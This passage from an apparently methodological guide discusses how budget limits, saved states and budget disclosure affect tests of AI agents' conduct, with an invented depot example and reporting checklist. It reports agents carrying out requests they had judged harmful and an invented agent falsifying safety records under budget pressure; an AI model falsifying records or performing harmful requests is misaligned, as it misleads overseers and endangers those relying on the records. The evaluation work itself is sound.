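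Testing on a real phone takes a lot of work because someone has to restore the phone and its apps to their original state after every run. Recorded traces are a compromise in which the agent sees the next recorded screen whatever it did on the last one, so its mistakes can't keep it from later steps. Sun and colleagues call this level a "conservative proxy" for behaviour on a real phone, presumably because an agent that chooses a different but workable route gets no credit.

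The main objection to starting late is that the agent did not produce the history it gets. Suppose the evaluator gives B a log that shows B preparing the orders in 20 tidy actions. B would normally have read dozens of files by then, and something in them might have changed its answer. B might also treat the log as someone else's work and be less likely to stick to it.

An evaluator who shortens a run by only asking the agent what it ought to do may measure its judgement but learn little about its conduct. When Sun and colleagues asked the model GUI-Owl-1.5-8B whether requests were harmful, it judged 68.8% of them harmful. Agents given the same kind of request as a task almost always carried it out.

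One answer to the objection is to use the agent's own history. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded complete runs, then gave the same agent its history up to the end of each turn and asked it a question. For the depot, the evaluator could let B work with a large budget, save the state of the simulation when the request arrives, and restart from there as often as needed.

This saves a lot of computation, but repeated answers from one starting point tend to be alike. If each of several starting points supplies m answers, and answers from the same point have a correlation of ρ, then:

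effective number of answers = total answers / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Suppose B needs 70 actions to reach the request and 5 to answer it. A hundred complete runs take 7,500 actions. Ten saved states with ten answers each take 10 × 70 + 100 × 5 = 1,200 actions. If answers from the same state have a correlation of 0.3, those 100 answers carry about as much information as 100 / 3.7 = 27 independent ones. The evaluator gets roughly a quarter of the information with less than a sixth of the actions. The saved states must come from runs with a generous budget, since only B's fastest runs would reach the request under a tight one.

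### Whether to tell the agent its budget

Current evidence suggests that many agents would not save enough of their budget for the decision even if they knew the limit, though in principle they could. Lin and colleagues asked five models, at each turn of a recorded run, how much more budget they would need to finish, and let them answer with a range or declare the task impossible. In all 20 combinations of model and environment, the models underestimated how much they still needed more often than they overestimated it. In runs that eventually failed, they still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget was gone.

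Sonthalia and colleagues' agents could check their remaining tokens and time at any point, and were told in their instructions that the software would stop them at the limit. More than a third of the runs hit the token limit anyway. In one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned that it should monitor its budget, then started a script that labelled thousands of items through separate calls to the model and soon used the budget up.

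Telling an agent its remaining budget is therefore a poor substitute for giving it a larger one, and may also change the behaviour under test. Pardo and colleagues' simulated cars adjusted their risk-taking only when they could see the remaining time. An agent that knows it has three actions left might falsify a safety record because checking it properly would take ten. Lin and colleagues recorded their runs without a budget constraint and asked for estimates afterwards, so their results show how well agents predict resource use, but not how seeing the remaining budget would affect their behaviour.

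By default, the test should match the intended use, so it should show a counter if the real depot's agent will see one. If nobody knows what the real agent will see, the evaluator can show the counter in a random half of the runs and compare the falsification rates. The evaluator can also use the runs without the counter to plot the curve over smaller budgets.

### Dividing a fixed total between runs

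Larger budgets per run usually mean fewer runs. Suppose the evaluator can run 4,000 actions in total for agent B. That allows 100 runs of 40 actions, 30 of which reach the request, or 50 runs of 80 actions, 45 of which reach it. The longer runs yield 50% more decisions, which lowers the standard error of the falsification rate from about 9 points to 7. They also reduce the share of runs without an answer from 70% to 10%. The evaluator can use fewer actions by ending each run once the agent has answered and had time to reverse its answer.

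It would be a mistake, however, to choose the cap that yields the most decisions per action. Imagine that half of an agent's runs reach the decision at action 10 and the other half at action 60, and that each run stops there. The agent misbehaves in 10% of the fast runs and 50% of the slow ones, so the true rate is 30%. With 4,200 actions to spend, the choice looks like this:

| Invented example | Cap of 10 actions | Cap of 60 actions |
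| --- | --- | --- |
| Average actions per run | 10 | 35 |
| Runs | 420 | 120 |
| Runs that reach the decision | 210 | 120 |
| Expected rate among those runs | 10% | 30% |
| Standard error | 2 points | 4 points |

A lower cap on each run allows more runs and so a more precise estimate, but it measures the wrong quantity if many runs end before the decision. An evaluator should first find a budget that gets nearly all runs to the decision, and only then use the rest of the total for more runs. If that leaves too few runs to detect a rare behaviour, starting runs from saved states is a better way to save resources than lowering the cap.

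### Limits in real use

Real agents run under limits too. When the limit is known and fixed, the result at that limit is the right one to use, because a test with a generous budget would describe an agent nobody will use. The limit is also part of what is being measured when a study tests how well agents manage scarce resources, as Wang et al. and Sonthalia et al. do.

But limits are often less strict in real use than in a test. A user whose agent stops before finishing can tell it to continue, and AISI points out that larger budgets become affordable as the price per token falls. Suppose the real depot stops B after 40 actions, but its owner resumes half of the unfinished runs for another 120. The invented sweep has 12 falsified records by action 40 and 33 by action 160. The owner should expect the 12 from the first 40 actions plus about half of the other 21, or about 22.5 per 100 runs,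 nearly twice what the 40-action test suggests.

If the agent doesn't know its budget, the long runs can provide both the 12% rate that applies to an owner with a firm limit of 40 actions and the rate of about 33% that applies to an owner with no limit. A test that stops at 40 actions can provide only the 12% rate.

### What to report about a budget

For each task, *DetourBench* publishes the shortest route, the informed route, the multiplier, the budget and the ratio of the budget to the shortest route. Readers can see at once how much room the agents had. A report on a test of conduct should also state:

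- every limit on the run, including limits on tokens, time, context and single replies, with the unit each one counts
- how the evaluator chose the budget, and whether this was before seeing any results
- what the agent knew about its budget
- the share of runs that reached the decision, for each agent and condition
- the result at a minimum of two budgets, with the number of repeats at each
- whether the software reserved any budget for the decision or started the run there, and who produced the history if it did
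- which runs the evaluator repeated or resumed, and why.

An entry for the invented depot might read: "Agent B had 160 actions per run and did not know the limit. We chose 160 after 29 pilot runs, the slowest of which reached the request at action 120. No other limit stopped a run. B reached the request in 98 of 100 runs and falsified the record in 33. By action 40, it had reached the request in 30 runs and falsified the record in 12."
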